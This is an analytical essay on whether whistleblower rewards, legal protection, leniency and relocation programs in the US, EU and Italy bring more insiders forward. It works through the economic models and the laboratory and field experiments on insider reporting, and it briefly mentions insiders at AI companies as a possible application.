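# Do Protection and Reward Programs Bring More Insiders Forward? The Evidence and What It Predicts for AI

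## The programs and what would show that they work

Governments often learn of fraud, corruption and organized crime from insiders, people who know of a violation through their work for, or membership in, the organization that commits it. Insiders who report can lose their jobs or careers, and those who report on the Mafia can be killed. Since the 1980s, legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to get more insiders to report by paying them, forbidding employers to punish them, shortening the sentences of those who took part, and helping some of them start a new life somewhere safe. This section asks whether more insiders report once a government makes such an offer, and whether their reports are any good. The answer matters first for fraud and the Mafia, but it also bears on whether an offer of relocation would bring forward people who know of violations at AI companies or in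 state AI programs.

### Four programs

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward program, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Any individual who voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law can claim a reward if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The informants in a case share 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. Outsiders who work out a fraud by independent analysis can also qualify, but regulators' own staff and anyone convicted of a crime related to the case cannot. Informants may stay anonymous until payment if they act through a lawyer.

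The same statute forbids retaliation. A worker whose employer retaliates can sue for reinstatement and twice the lost pay. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page, the worker must have reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. A worker who reported only to a manager or compliance office cannot sue under this provision.

The False Claims Act is older than the SEC program and works through the courts. It covers people who knowingly make false claims for federal money, for instance by billing a public health program for treatment nobody received. Congress strengthened it in 1986 to give private persons more reason to sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit. Under the U.S. Code, the person files the complaint under seal and gives the government the evidence. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department decides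 whether to take over the case. If it does, the person receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If it declines, the person may continue alone, for 25 to 30 percent. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted of taking part in it receives nothing. The remedies for retaliation resemble those in the SEC program and also cover contractors and agents.

A Florida court held the Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional, but an appeals court vacated that ruling on September 1, 2026 (Littler, *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet*, 2026). The appeals court left other constitutional objections undecided, and Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* predicts a petition to the Supreme Court.

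The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work. It covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants. Organizations with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Insiders may also report directly to a public authority. If an insider later suffers harm at work and sues, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Employers cannot use a contract to avoid any of these rules.

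The Directive requires no reward, though member states may offer financial help during legal proceedings. It also leaves national rules on classified information unchanged, so it offers little to most state insiders (officials, soldiers and scientists who know of violations by their own government). Member states had until December 2021 to pass national laws implementing the Directive. All 27 had done so by April 2026, but Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rates none of them as fully compliant.

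Italy's program differs from the others because most of the people it serves are criminals. The so-called 1991 law consists of two decrees. The first, *Decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8* (1991), protects people who are in grave and present danger because they have given evidence about terrorism or Mafia-type crime. The second, from May of that year, reduces sentences for Mafia offenders who break with the group and help the authorities. They face 12 to 20 years instead of life imprisonment, and other sentences fall by a third to a half, according to a summary in the record of the Camera dei Deputati (2001), the lower house of parliament. A former member who testifies on these terms is known as a collaborator.

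A central commission decides on protection case by case, usually on a prosecutor's proposal. Under the first decree, as parliament amended it in 2001, the testimony must be reliable and also new, complete or otherwise important. The commission can then move the collaborator and the people who live with them to a protected place, change their identities, and pay for housing, medical and legal costs. A collaborator who cannot work receives an allowance of up to five times the basic state benefit. In return, the collaborator submits to questioning, declares all assets and gives up criminal earnings.

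Some witnesses, such as a shopkeeper who testifies against extortionists, need the same protection even though they never belonged to the group. Italian law calls such a person a *testimone di giustizia*, an innocent witness. According to a later paper of the Camera dei Deputati, the authorities in practice treated these witnesses just like collaborators before 2001. They now have their own statute, *Legge 11 gennaio 2018, n. 6* (2018).

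### Four tools

The four programs use four tools: rewards, legal protection, relocation and leniency. A reward is money for information that leads to a successful case. It comes late, because the authority must first win the case and, at the SEC, collect the sanctions. Legal protection also tends to come late, because the insider loses the job and then sues to get it back. Relocation comes earlier, since the state moves the insider before the threatened harm occurs. Leniency helps only people who face punishment themselves, whereas both American programs deny money to anyone with a related conviction.

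| Program | Reward | Legal protection | Leniency | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC program (2010) | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Yes | No | No |
| False Claims Act (as amended 1986) | Usually 15–30% of the recovery | Yes | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | None required | Yes, with reporting channels | No | No |
| Italy's law (1991) | No, only living support | Limited: job kept or moved | Yes | Yes |

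The EU Directive shields insiders from liability for breaking a duty of secrecy when they report, but not from liability for any part they played in the violation. *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009) describes as rewards the wages and housing that some Italian collaborators receive. That term fits only loosely, because the allowance replaces income that a person in hiding cannot earn and does not grow with the size of the case.

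The table also shows that the effect of any single tool is hard to isolate, because the programs combine several. When Congress created the SEC program, it introduced rewards, new remedies for retaliation and a duty of confidentiality on the same day, so each could have contributed to a later rise in reports. Italy introduced leniency and relocation within four months of each other. Only the Directive comes close to testing a single tool, and even it combined legal protection with new reporting channels. No program in the table combines rewards with relocation, and the only one that offers relocation was designed for people whom armed criminals want to kill.

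### What counts as success

Tips are the easiest outcome to count. A tip is any report of a suspected violation that reaches an authority, whether or not it proves useful. Tip counts can be badly misleading, because a few people can raise them sharply without the program working any better. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

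So it makes more sense to count useful tips, those that start an investigation or carry one forward, but it is hard to find a sign of usefulness that outsiders can see. The most obvious one is a reward. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 rewards in fiscal 2026, up from 48. But a reward follows the end of a case, so each year's figure reflects tips from earlier years, and it leaves out good tips that led to sanctions of less than $1 million. Counting only rewards that have been paid would leave out even more. The SEC says one informant untangled complicated transactions for its staff, pointed them to key witnesses and helped them prepare subpoenas, yet it paid this person nothing at the time of its order because it had not yet collected any money.

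Proven cases are a stricter test because a court or agency has established that the violation took place, but they depend on the enforcer as much as on the insider. According to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, the SEC brought 22 percent fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 than the year before. The agency may have received fewer good tips, but it may equally have had other priorities. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement leaders do not measure their success by the number of cases.

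Governments ultimately want fewer violations. Some of the reduction should come from deterrence, because some people won't break the rules if they expect someone to report them. Deterred violations leave no record, and they make the other three measures harder to interpret, since a program that deters most fraud will eventually receive fewer tips and prove fewer cases. Offers to insiders also don't always deter. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, leniency makes it riskier for a boss to trust his men, but it also lowers the punishment a recruit expects, which makes recruits cheaper to hire.

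### The missing denominator

If tips rise after a new law, the law may have given more insiders the courage, or the financial motive, to speak. Checking this requires the share of insiders who report, which is the number who reported divided by the number who knew of a violation and could have reported it. Authorities know how many reported, but nobody knows how many could have, because insiders who stay silent leave no record.

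A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If we leave aside tips from outsiders and cranks,

tips = violations × insiders who know of each × share who report.

Suppose a hypothetical industry has 1,000 violations a year, five insiders know of each, and 2 percent of them are willing to report. The authority receives 100 tips. If a reward raises the share to 3 percent, it receives 150. It also receives 150 if the reward changes nobody's mind and violations rise to 1,500. If the program works so well that the share rises to 5 percent and deterrence cuts violations to 400, the authority still receives 100 tips.

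The number of violations changes, sometimes quickly, so reports can rise even when the reward stays the same. Private persons filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, about a third more than the 980 filed the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Congress had not changed the reward shares in between. The Department was pursuing fraud in pandemic relief, a kind of spending that had not existed a few years earlier, and it had launched a task force against the evasion of customs duties. There may have been more fraud to report, or more lawyers looking for it.

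The effect of publicity is even harder to separate from the effect of the law, because a new law is itself news. The European Union Directive requires authorities to publish their contact details and explain how the protection works, so people learn that a channel exists just as it becomes safer to use. The Directive also requires organizations and authorities to keep a record of every report. Reports that a manager would once have heard and forgotten are now recorded, so the total can grow even if no more people speak up than before.

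The official statistics do little to show whether the Directive works. Each year member states send the European Commission the number of reports that public authorities received, what came of them and the money involved, if they hold those figures centrally. The figures exclude internal reports, even though the Directive tells member states to encourage insiders to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work. If that policy succeeded, some reports would go to employers instead of the authorities, and the official count could fall.

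### Natural experiments

Researchers avoid much of this problem with a natural experiment, in which they compare people affected by a change in law or circumstance with people who weren't. Suppose two similar states each get 100 tips a year about fraudulent hospital bills, and only one starts paying rewards. Over the next year, that state gets 160 tips and its neighbor gets 130. The neighbor's 30 extra tips can't be due to the reward, so they must come from something that affected both states, perhaps a national scandal. Subtracting those 30 from the first state's increase of 60 leaves 30, the best estimate of how many tips the reward added.

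This method reduces the need for the missing denominator, though it does not supply it. If violations, and the number of people who know of them, would have changed in the same way in both states without the reward, those changes cancel out in the comparison. The method depends on this assumption. A state that adopts rewards because fraud is already rising is a poor match for a neighbor where fraud is stable.

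Italy's decrees took effect across the whole country, so no province could serve as an unaffected comparison. The decrees could still affect some places much more than others, because courts in four of the twenty regions handed down more than 93 percent of the convictions for Mafia membership between 1982 and 2001. Acconcia and colleagues used data on 95 provinces and linked the program to more prosecutions and less crime. But Italy raised the penalties for Mafia members at the same time, and fear of longer sentences may change bosses' behavior in much the same way as fear of informers.

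## What theory predicts about an insider's decision to report

Acconcia and colleagues built a simple model of the informer's choice before they tested it on Italian data. The model separates the parts of an insider's situation that a government can change from the parts it cannot. A later version, *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013), gives the clearest account.

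### The accomplice's choice

The criminal organization in the model consists of a boss, who plans a crime, and a soldier, whom he pays to carry it out. The authorities may then open an investigation, and if they do, the soldier must either stand trial or testify against the boss. Some officials are honest and try to convict him, while others have ties to the organization and acquit whenever they can. The soldier doesn't know which kind he will face.

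If he stays silent, he risks a sentence S. The chance of conviction is h × p, where h is the share of officials who are honest and p is the chance that an honest official convicts him. He also bears a personal cost of standing trial, which might reflect fear of prison, worry about his children or lost faith in his associates. This cost differs from one soldier to the next. If he talks, he serves a reduced sentence for certain, because the state waives only a share a of it. He also suffers a retaliation loss L, meaning everything he expects to lose through reprisals. The model measures all of these in the same units, as if they were sums of money. The soldier talks when his personal cost of standing trial exceeds

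(1 − a − h × p) × S + L.

A hypothetical soldier would lose 10 by serving his full sentence. If he talks, the state waives half the sentence, but he loses 6 to retaliation, for a total loss of 11. If he stays silent, he has a 40 percent chance of conviction, so he faces an expected loss of 4 plus his personal loss from a trial. He therefore talks only if that personal loss is above 7. If personal losses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 30 percent of soldiers talk. If the state moves collaborators and their families somewhere safe and the retaliation loss falls to 1, the threshold drops to 2 and 80 percent talk.

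| Hypothetical case | Sentence waived | Chance of conviction if silent | Retaliation loss | Threshold | Share who talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 6 | 7 | 30% |
| Better protection | 50% | 40% | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| Full amnesty | 100% | 40% | 6 | 2 | 80% |
| More corrupt officials | 50% | 10% | 6 | 10 | None |

Waiving the whole sentence has the same effect here as moving the family to safety, because the soldier cares only about the total. The last row shows how much his decision depends on the courts. If he expects a friendly official to acquit him, even a large discount gives him little reason to talk, because he will probably never serve the sentence.

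The jump from 30 to 80 percent follows from the assumption that personal costs are spread evenly, so it is not a forecast. If nearly every soldier had a cost between 3 and 6, the same protection would raise the share who talk from almost none to almost all. If nearly every soldier had a cost below 2, it would change almost nothing. The effect of any offer depends on how many people are close to the threshold when the government makes it, which is another number nobody can observe.

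Acconcia and colleagues also treat the retaliation loss as fixed, though they discuss what would happen if the boss could choose it. Punishing an informer takes effort, but it may frighten others into silence for years. A boss might therefore respond to a better protection program by threatening more. Corrupt officials could also weaken the program by helping him find the informer.

### Insiders who committed no crime

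An innocent insider, such as a bookkeeper who comes across a fraud, has no sentence to reduce. With S at zero, the formula shrinks to L. The personal cost of standing trial disappears as well, because nobody is prosecuting the bookkeeper. Only conscience makes silence costly, unless the government adds a reward. A natural extension of the model is that an innocent insider reports when

conscience + expected reward > L.

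Conscience here means how much it bothers a person to know of a violation and say nothing. If this is spread evenly from 0 to 5 across insiders and the retaliation loss is again 6, nobody reports. A reward of 30 with a one-in-ten chance of being paid is worth 3 to someone who doesn't mind risk, and it would lead 40 percent of insiders to report. Protection that cuts the retaliation loss to 1 would lead 80 percent to report without any reward. Most people do mind risk, so a distant and uncertain reward is probably worth less than 3 to them. Money may also weaken conscience, a possibility called crowding out that researchers have tested in experiments.

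An investigation also forces the soldier to choose, while the bookkeeper can wait indefinitely. Acconcia and colleagues assume that the soldier cannot talk before the investigation opens, because Italian accomplices rarely did. When they add a second soldier to the model, each becomes more willing to talk for fear that the other will talk first. Innocent colleagues may instead stay quiet, each hoping that someone else will speak and bear the reprisals.

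Many real insiders fall between these two cases. An accountant who entered false figures on a manager's orders could face a sentence, though a far lighter one than a Mafia soldier would. A promise not to prosecute may be worth more to the accountant than a reward, which the American programs described earlier would not pay after a related conviction.

### When leniency makes crime cheaper

Leniency makes soldiers cheaper to hire, because their pay has to cover the punishment they expect, and leniency reduces that punishment. Acconcia and colleagues call this the dark side of leniency. They call the boss's greater risk of conviction the bright side. A legislator who wants to minimize crime has to weigh the two effects.

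Each increase in leniency persuades a few more soldiers to talk, but it also shortens the sentences of those who would have talked anyway. At first there are no such soldiers, so some leniency is always better than none. Later, the shorter sentences weaken deterrence more than the extra testimony strengthens it. Suppose testimony adds 6 to the boss's expected punishment, and keep the other numbers from the soldier's example. Crime is then lowest when 60 percent of soldiers talk, which means a threshold of 4. With a retaliation loss of 6, the state has to waive 80 percent of the sentence to reach that threshold. If protection cuts the loss to 1, it needs to waive only 30 percent. The offer that brought in 80 percent of soldiers was too generous because the state improved protection without also reducing leniency.

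If the retaliation loss in this example rises above 8, even a full amnesty is not enough, and the state must also pay a reward. At a loss of 9, the reward must be worth 1. Acconcia and colleagues find that a reward is more likely to be necessary when the organization can hurt informers badly, when their testimony is especially valuable, or when members are so loyal that few of them fear a trial. Their example is the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian Mafia, whose members are mostly related by blood.

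In this model, protection has the same drawback as leniency. A recruit who knows that the state will move him to safety if things go wrong can accept lower pay for the crime. This drawback applies much less to innocent insiders, who aren't being paid to risk prison. Protecting a bookkeeper from reprisals doesn't make fraud cheaper to commit, and it should make fraud riskier.

### Rewards and false reports

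Rewards may tempt people to lie. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who can report the violation or invent one. The employee suffers some personal harm from reporting, and an invented report has some chance of succeeding.

Givati finds that the best reward at first grows as lies become more likely to succeed. If an honest employer may be punished anyway, employers have less reason to obey the law. To restore that incentive, the government has to make violations riskier, and a larger reward does this by making a true report more likely. Beyond some point, however, the reward needed to deter the employer is so large that it will almost certainly produce a lie, and the government does better to offer nothing. Givati's later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2018), criticizes the rules that guide the SEC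 and the US tax authority in setting rewards because they don't account for the risk of false reports.

What the insider loses by reporting has a similar effect. As that loss grows, the government must pay more to obtain reports, until it becomes better to pay nothing and tolerate the violation than to ruin the people who report it. That point depends on how much harm the violation does. A government might reasonably tolerate some padded expense claims to spare employees, but tolerating a poisoned water supply would be justified only if insiders stood to lose a great deal by reporting it. Instead of tolerating the violation, the government can also protect insiders, which directly reduces their losses.

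Givati considers a penalty for unsuccessful reports only as an extension of his basic model. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, make it central to theirs. An insider who files a report receives a reward R if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty f if it acquits. Courts sometimes acquit guilty firms and convict innocent ones. An insider reports when the odds of conviction exceed f/R, and those odds are higher for a truthful report than for a false one. The government therefore wants f/R to fall between the two odds, so that truthful insiders report and liars don't.

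Suppose courts convict 80 percent of guilty firms and 10 percent of innocent ones. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 for a true report and 1 to 9 for a false one. With a reward of $900,000, any penalty between $100,000 and $3.6 million deters false reports without deterring true ones. If weaker courts convict 55 percent of guilty firms and 40 percent of innocent ones, the penalty must be between $600,000 and $1.1 million. That range leaves little room for error, and few employees could pay even the lower figure. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for lying, and that countries with weak courts should not adopt such programs.

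Retaliation changes the sums, because the insider suffers it whether the court convicts or acquits. Buccirossi and colleagues show that a reward of

R = f + 2P

is enough to get the right behavior, where P is the insider's loss from retaliation. At this reward an insider breaks even on a case with a 50 percent chance of success. Anyone with a better case gains by reporting, and anyone with a worse one loses. If the penalty for lying is $100,000 and retaliation would cost $300,000, the reward should be $700,000. If retaliation would cost $2 million, it should be $4.1 million. Protection is therefore worth a lot to a government that pays rewards, since each dollar of retaliation it prevents saves two dollars of reward under this rule.

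Courts may also react to rewards by demanding stronger evidence from witnesses who stand to gain. This makes both false and true reports less likely to succeed, and a court that demands too much will leave honest insiders with no reason to speak. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, this worry seems to be one reason officials in the Justice Department's antitrust division opposed rewards for reporting cartels. Only greater accuracy in court makes true reports more likely to succeed while making false ones less likely to.

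An employer can also try to buy the insider's silence. Buccirossi and colleagues suppose that a guilty firm learns of the threat through an internal report and offers the insider a promotion or a bribe. A firm that expects to pay $8 million if the insider goes to the authorities will give up to $8 million to prevent it. An insider whose reward is 30 percent of the penalty can expect at most $2.4 million from reporting. The firm can therefore outbid the government, unless the deal is costly to arrange or the insider refuses on principle. This is why the economists oppose any rule that requires insiders to report internally first.

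That advice suits firms whose top managers are the culprits. In other firms, an internal report may stop a violation before it does any harm. Iwasaki (2025) models how rewards from an authority affect such reports, and finds that as the reward grows, the chance of an internal report first rises, then falls to zero. Presumably a modest reward gives managers a reason to listen, but a large one leads insiders to go straight to the authority.

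### Intimidation

An offender can deter an insider from reporting with a threat that never has to be carried out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), where an authority relies on reports that it cannot verify. If the authority acts only when an insider reports, the offender can infer from an inspection that the insider talked. The offender can then threaten to punish the insider whenever inspectors appear, and the insider can avoid punishment by staying silent.

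Their remedy is to act sometimes without a report. Suppose an inspectorate visits every site where an insider reports, and also 40 percent of the sites where nobody does. If a manager has threatened a punishment worth 10 whenever inspectors come, an insider who stays silent now expects a loss of 4, so reporting adds only 6 instead of the full 10. A manager who carries out the threat will also often punish loyal employees, which hurts the manager too. The drawbacks are that the inspectorate wastes some visits and that the insider's cover lasts only until prosecutors present the insider's testimony in court. Relocation makes the insider easy to identify, because an employee suddenly vanishes, but the insider no longer needs to be anonymous.

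The same model gives an authority another reason not to treat a year with few reports as good news, because the threats may be keeping insiders silent.

When an offender's conduct has several witnesses, each has to guess whether the others will speak. Pei and Strulovici (2020) consider offenders who can commit several offenses, each seen by a different witness, and who may retaliate against accusers. Retaliation is most dangerous for a witness whose accusation fails, so witnesses prefer to speak when they expect others to do so too. If a single overall judgment of guilt brings a severe punishment, an offender has reason to limit himself to one offense. The person who saw it then expects to be the only accuser and stays quiet, while someone who saw nothing may expect others to join in. Harsher punishment can therefore make accusations less informative and increase crime.

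### Filtering weak tips

Penalties for lying don't deter people who are sincerely wrong. Most American programs require insiders to swear to their information under penalty of perjury, and Buccirossi and colleagues doubt that fabricated reports have been a major problem in those programs. The two people who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in one year may have believed everything they wrote, but someone still has to read such tips.

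Rewards can reduce detection if they attract more tips than an agency can check. A hypothetical agency receives 10 true tips and 90 false ones before it offers rewards, and 20 true tips and 480 false ones afterwards. If it can check them all, it detects twice as many violations, even though the share of true tips has fallen from 10 to 4 percent. If it has staff to check only 100 and picks them at random, it detects an average of 4 violations, down from 10.

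Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction* (2014), argue that the False Claims Act discourages weak reports better than the SEC program does. A person who files a qui tam suit, a private lawsuit on the government's behalf, has to spend time and money on it and gets nothing back if it fails. Sending a tip to the SEC takes almost no time or money. People usually know better than the government how strong their evidence is, so the risk of losing time and money on a failed suit should discourage those with weak cases.

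Suppose losing a suit costs $200,000 and winning brings $1 million. An insider with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect to gain $520,000 and files. One with a 5 percent chance can expect to lose $140,000 and doesn't file. If the reward rises to $5 million, the insider with the weak case can expect to gain $60,000, so both file. Raising rewards can therefore bring in the weak cases that the lawsuit was supposed to keep out. Casey and Niblett accept large rewards as long as the cost of losing rises with them.

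Retaliation also discourages weak reports, but it doesn't separate them well from strong ones. The cost of losing a lawsuit falls mainly on people with poor evidence, whereas an employer may blacklist an honest employee as readily as one with a baseless complaint. Legal costs don't always deter the right people either. Casey and Niblett assume that people don't mind risk and care mainly about money, though they acknowledge that some insiders act from morality or revenge. An angry former employee may sue on weak evidence and accept the loss, while someone with excellent evidence may be too afraid to sue, particularly if losing the case would mean losing their house. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can take on some of this risk, and they have their own reasons to reject weak cases.

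An agency can also get better at screening tips. If the hypothetical agency could discard three-quarters of the false tips at a glance, it would have 140 left to check instead of 500, including all 20 true ones. Whether rewards produce too many false tips therefore depends partly on how quickly an agency can recognize them.

### Promises that a government can break

All of these calculations assume that the insider believes the offer. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, the legislator announces the amnesty before the crime takes place and cannot withdraw it. A real government can go back on its promise once the insider has spoken. By then it has the information, and keeping the promise costs money and may be embarrassing, especially if the insider is a murderer. Its main selfish reason to keep the promise is that future insiders may not trust its offers if it doesn't.

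The more an insider doubts an offer of protection, the less it affects his decision. In the soldier's example, relocation cuts the retaliation loss from 6 to 1. If he thinks there is only an even chance that the state will relocate him, he expects a loss of 3.5. The threshold is then 4.5, and 55 percent of soldiers talk instead of 80. If he puts the chance at one in five, 40 percent talk, only 10 points more than without the offer. A government could therefore spend heavily on safe houses and see little response if soldiers don't trust it to use them.

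Laws can make a promise of a reward harder to break. The False Claims Act sets the range of the insider's share, and a court oversees the case. Casey and Niblett describe a weaker guarantee at the SEC, which decides whether to pay, whom to pay and how much. Courts cannot review the amount if it falls within the statutory range, and they largely defer to the SEC on its other decisions. The US tax authority had full discretion over its rewards until 2006, when Congress made them mandatory for large cases.

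Governments have good reason to hold something back until they have checked what the insider tells them. Rewarding insiders early attracts people with little to say, but if the reward comes late, the insider has to trust the government after giving it information he can't take back. In 2001, Italy moved toward checking first. According to Acconcia and colleagues, an accomplice must now reveal everything he knows within six months, and the authorities assess his reliability before they admit him to the program. This should improve testimony, but the accomplice gives up his bargaining power before he knows whether the state will accept him.

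The problem is worse for protection than for rewards. A court can order a government to pay an overdue reward with interest, but it can't help an insider whom the organization has already killed. The government can solve this by relocating the insider before the testimony, but it then risks having relocated someone who knows very little.

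## Laboratory and survey experiments on rewards and protection

Experiments avoid two of the problems described so far. Researchers pay what they promise at the end of a session, so participants have little reason to doubt an offer. Researchers also know how many participants saw a violation and how many were willing to report it.

Most of the experiments have a similar design. One participant can make money at other people's expense. Another finds out and can report it, and the researchers randomly vary what this person gains or loses by reporting. If reporting then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference in gains or losses caused it.

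The stakes in these experiments are tiny, though. Participants in three of the main experiments earned an average of €9, €21 and $29 per session, and the worst reprisal cost them a few euros. Nobody risks losing a career or having to leave their country, and none of the experiments offers relocation. The experiments can show whether an offer raises or lowers reporting, whether two offers strengthen or weaken each other, and whether people lie to take advantage of one, but not how many insiders would speak if their livelihoods or lives were at risk. Survey experiments can describe much larger stakes, but they only measure what people say they would do. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) note in *Whistleblowing* that such intentions seem to correlate rather weakly with actual reporting.

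### Rewards for innocent insiders

For *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo recruited 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Most played the manager or one of the two employees of a small firm, and the rest played members of the public. A manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public $1. The two employees split half of the fund, so they profited from the crime. Reporting it cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In about half of the sessions, a $5 reward turned the employee's loss into a gain of $2.50.

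Across sessions, the researchers also varied whether the public knew that law-breaking cost them money and whether members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to any employee who reported.

| Situation | Willing to report, no reward | Willing to report, with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
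| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four situations. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable, but these three gaps are too large to be due to chance. Public judgment tended to reduce reporting when the public didn't know about its loss, perhaps because employees expected to look like snitches. But when the public did know and there was a reward, the prospect of smiling or frowning faces from the public raised reporting from 21 to 57 percent. Secrecy may therefore help most where the harm is hard to see, as with insider trading, and publicity may even encourage insiders where the victims know what they have lost.

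The employees had to decide whether to report before they knew whether their manager had broken the law. People may behave differently when they have just caught someone and are angry or frightened. Only about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law, too few to tell whether rewards deterred lawbreaking.

Schmolke and Utikal found that even smaller sums raise reporting. They divided 505 participants at a German university into groups of five and gave everyone 100 points, worth €5. One member could raise his own points and one other member's to 120 by cutting a third member's to 60. The fifth member acted as the authority. The other four knew what had been chosen and could report it to the authority for a fee of 6 points. Some groups could earn a reward of 10 or 50 points (€0.50 or €2.50) for reporting. Others faced a fine of the same size for staying silent, and one set of groups only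 read that they were obliged to report. Rewards, fines and the instruction alone all increased reporting, and fines had the largest effect.

The fines and rewards gave participants the same financial incentive to report. With either a reward or a fine of 50 points, a participant ended up 44 points better off by reporting than by staying silent. The fine probably worked better because people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. Outside the laboratory, however, an authority can fine silent insiders only if it finds out who they are. It doesn't have to find insiders to reward them, since they identify themselves when they report.

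People who lost money through the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or profited. In a second experiment, with 364 participants, these victims were also more likely to report when the authority had also lost money. This is discouraging for internal reporting, because employers often gain from violations, at least at first.

Other laboratory studies also find that rewards increase reporting. According to Schmolke and Utikal, Breuer (2013) found that bystanders reported tax evasion more often when they could earn a reward, and that larger rewards had larger effects. Stikeleather (2016) found that rewards increased reporting of theft from a company. His participants also reported more when their wages were higher, which leaves the employer with less to gain from adding a reward.

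None of these experiments tests whether rewards invite false reports. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, employees could only report managers who had broken the law, and in Schmolke and Utikal's, a report revealed what had happened.

### Whether money weakens conscience

The most common psychological objection to rewards is crowding out. Critics often cite a survey experiment by Feldman and Lobel (2010), which asked people to imagine discovering that their employer was committing fraud. Participants said how likely they were to report it under different legal regimes, including protection from retaliation, a duty to report, a fine for silence, and a reward of either $1,000 or $1 million.

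People were more willing to report a fraud that they considered more serious. Those who felt a strong inner obligation to report gave similar answers under every legal regime. The law made more difference to people without that sense of obligation. Among them, high rewards and fines produced the most willingness to report, and the $1,000 reward produced the least. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) quotes Feldman and Lobel's conclusion that a low reward produces fewer reports from these people than protection or a duty alone. The reward is too small to motivate them, and most people no longer regard reporting as good citizenship once it is paid.

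If these answers predict behavior, the choice of law matters least for violations that appall the people who discover them. This conclusion is tentative because Schmolke and Utikal describe the differences between the regimes as rather small. Participants also predicted that they would report more often than other people would, which suggests that they overestimated their own willingness to report.

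A field experiment in Afghanistan provides stronger evidence of crowding out. It is one of the few studies outside Western countries, and its participants believed they could do real harm. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (2021), Fiorin worked with the Ministry of Education to survey 2,040 school employees by phone, asking them in confidence whether colleagues had been absent. Absence was a serious problem, since unannounced visits a few months earlier had found about 18 percent of staff missing. Fiorin offered some employees money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some that the ministry might see their answers and gave examples of the penalties absentees could face, while assuring others that the ministry would never see their answers.

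When colleagues could be punished, 15 percent of employees who were offered no reward reported an absence, compared with 10 percent of those offered one. When colleagues could not be punished, the reward raised reporting from 6 to 12 percent.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo put this reward at about $1.30 and doubt that the result applies to American programs, where the smallest possible reward is around $100,000. They are right that nobody should extrapolate to those programs, but the small size of the reward can't explain the result by itself. The same sum encouraged reporting when reports harmed no one. Schmolke and Utikal's €0.50 reward also encouraged reporting. Fiorin's explanation is that many people find it wrong to take money for hurting a colleague. In later interviews, 58 percent of employees supported unpaid reporting of absences, but 69 percent had reservations about paid reporting. The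 reward reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paid reports.

Crowding out should be weaker for an American insider, who is often reporting a boss instead of a peer and may be giving up a career to do it. A large payment then looks more like compensation. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues (2019), in which a $56,000 reward made people more willing to report to a tax authority. They add that insiders with moral objections can decline the money, as one Deutsche Bank employee did. This argument is less convincing, because colleagues who know that a reward exists may suspect that an insider acted for money even if the insider declined it.

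Butler and colleagues tested a version of this worry. They expected that a reward might make employees less hopeful of public approval, and so less encouraged by the prospect of it. Instead, public judgment increased reporting most when there was also a reward. The only sign of crowding out was in the third row of the table above, where the reward had no effect when the public knew of its loss but couldn't respond. They suggest that money may have displaced a moral motive there, but they didn't design the experiment to test this. The samples were also small, with five of 22 employees willing to report without a reward and five of 24 with one.

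Crowding out therefore seems to occur only under particular conditions, above all when an insider is offered a small payment for harming someone they regard as an equal. Governments might avoid it by offering prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the insider. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. They also found weak evidence that these rewards worked by making the report seem more moral. However, the study concerned internal reports, and a payment to others wouldn't replace an insider's lost salary.

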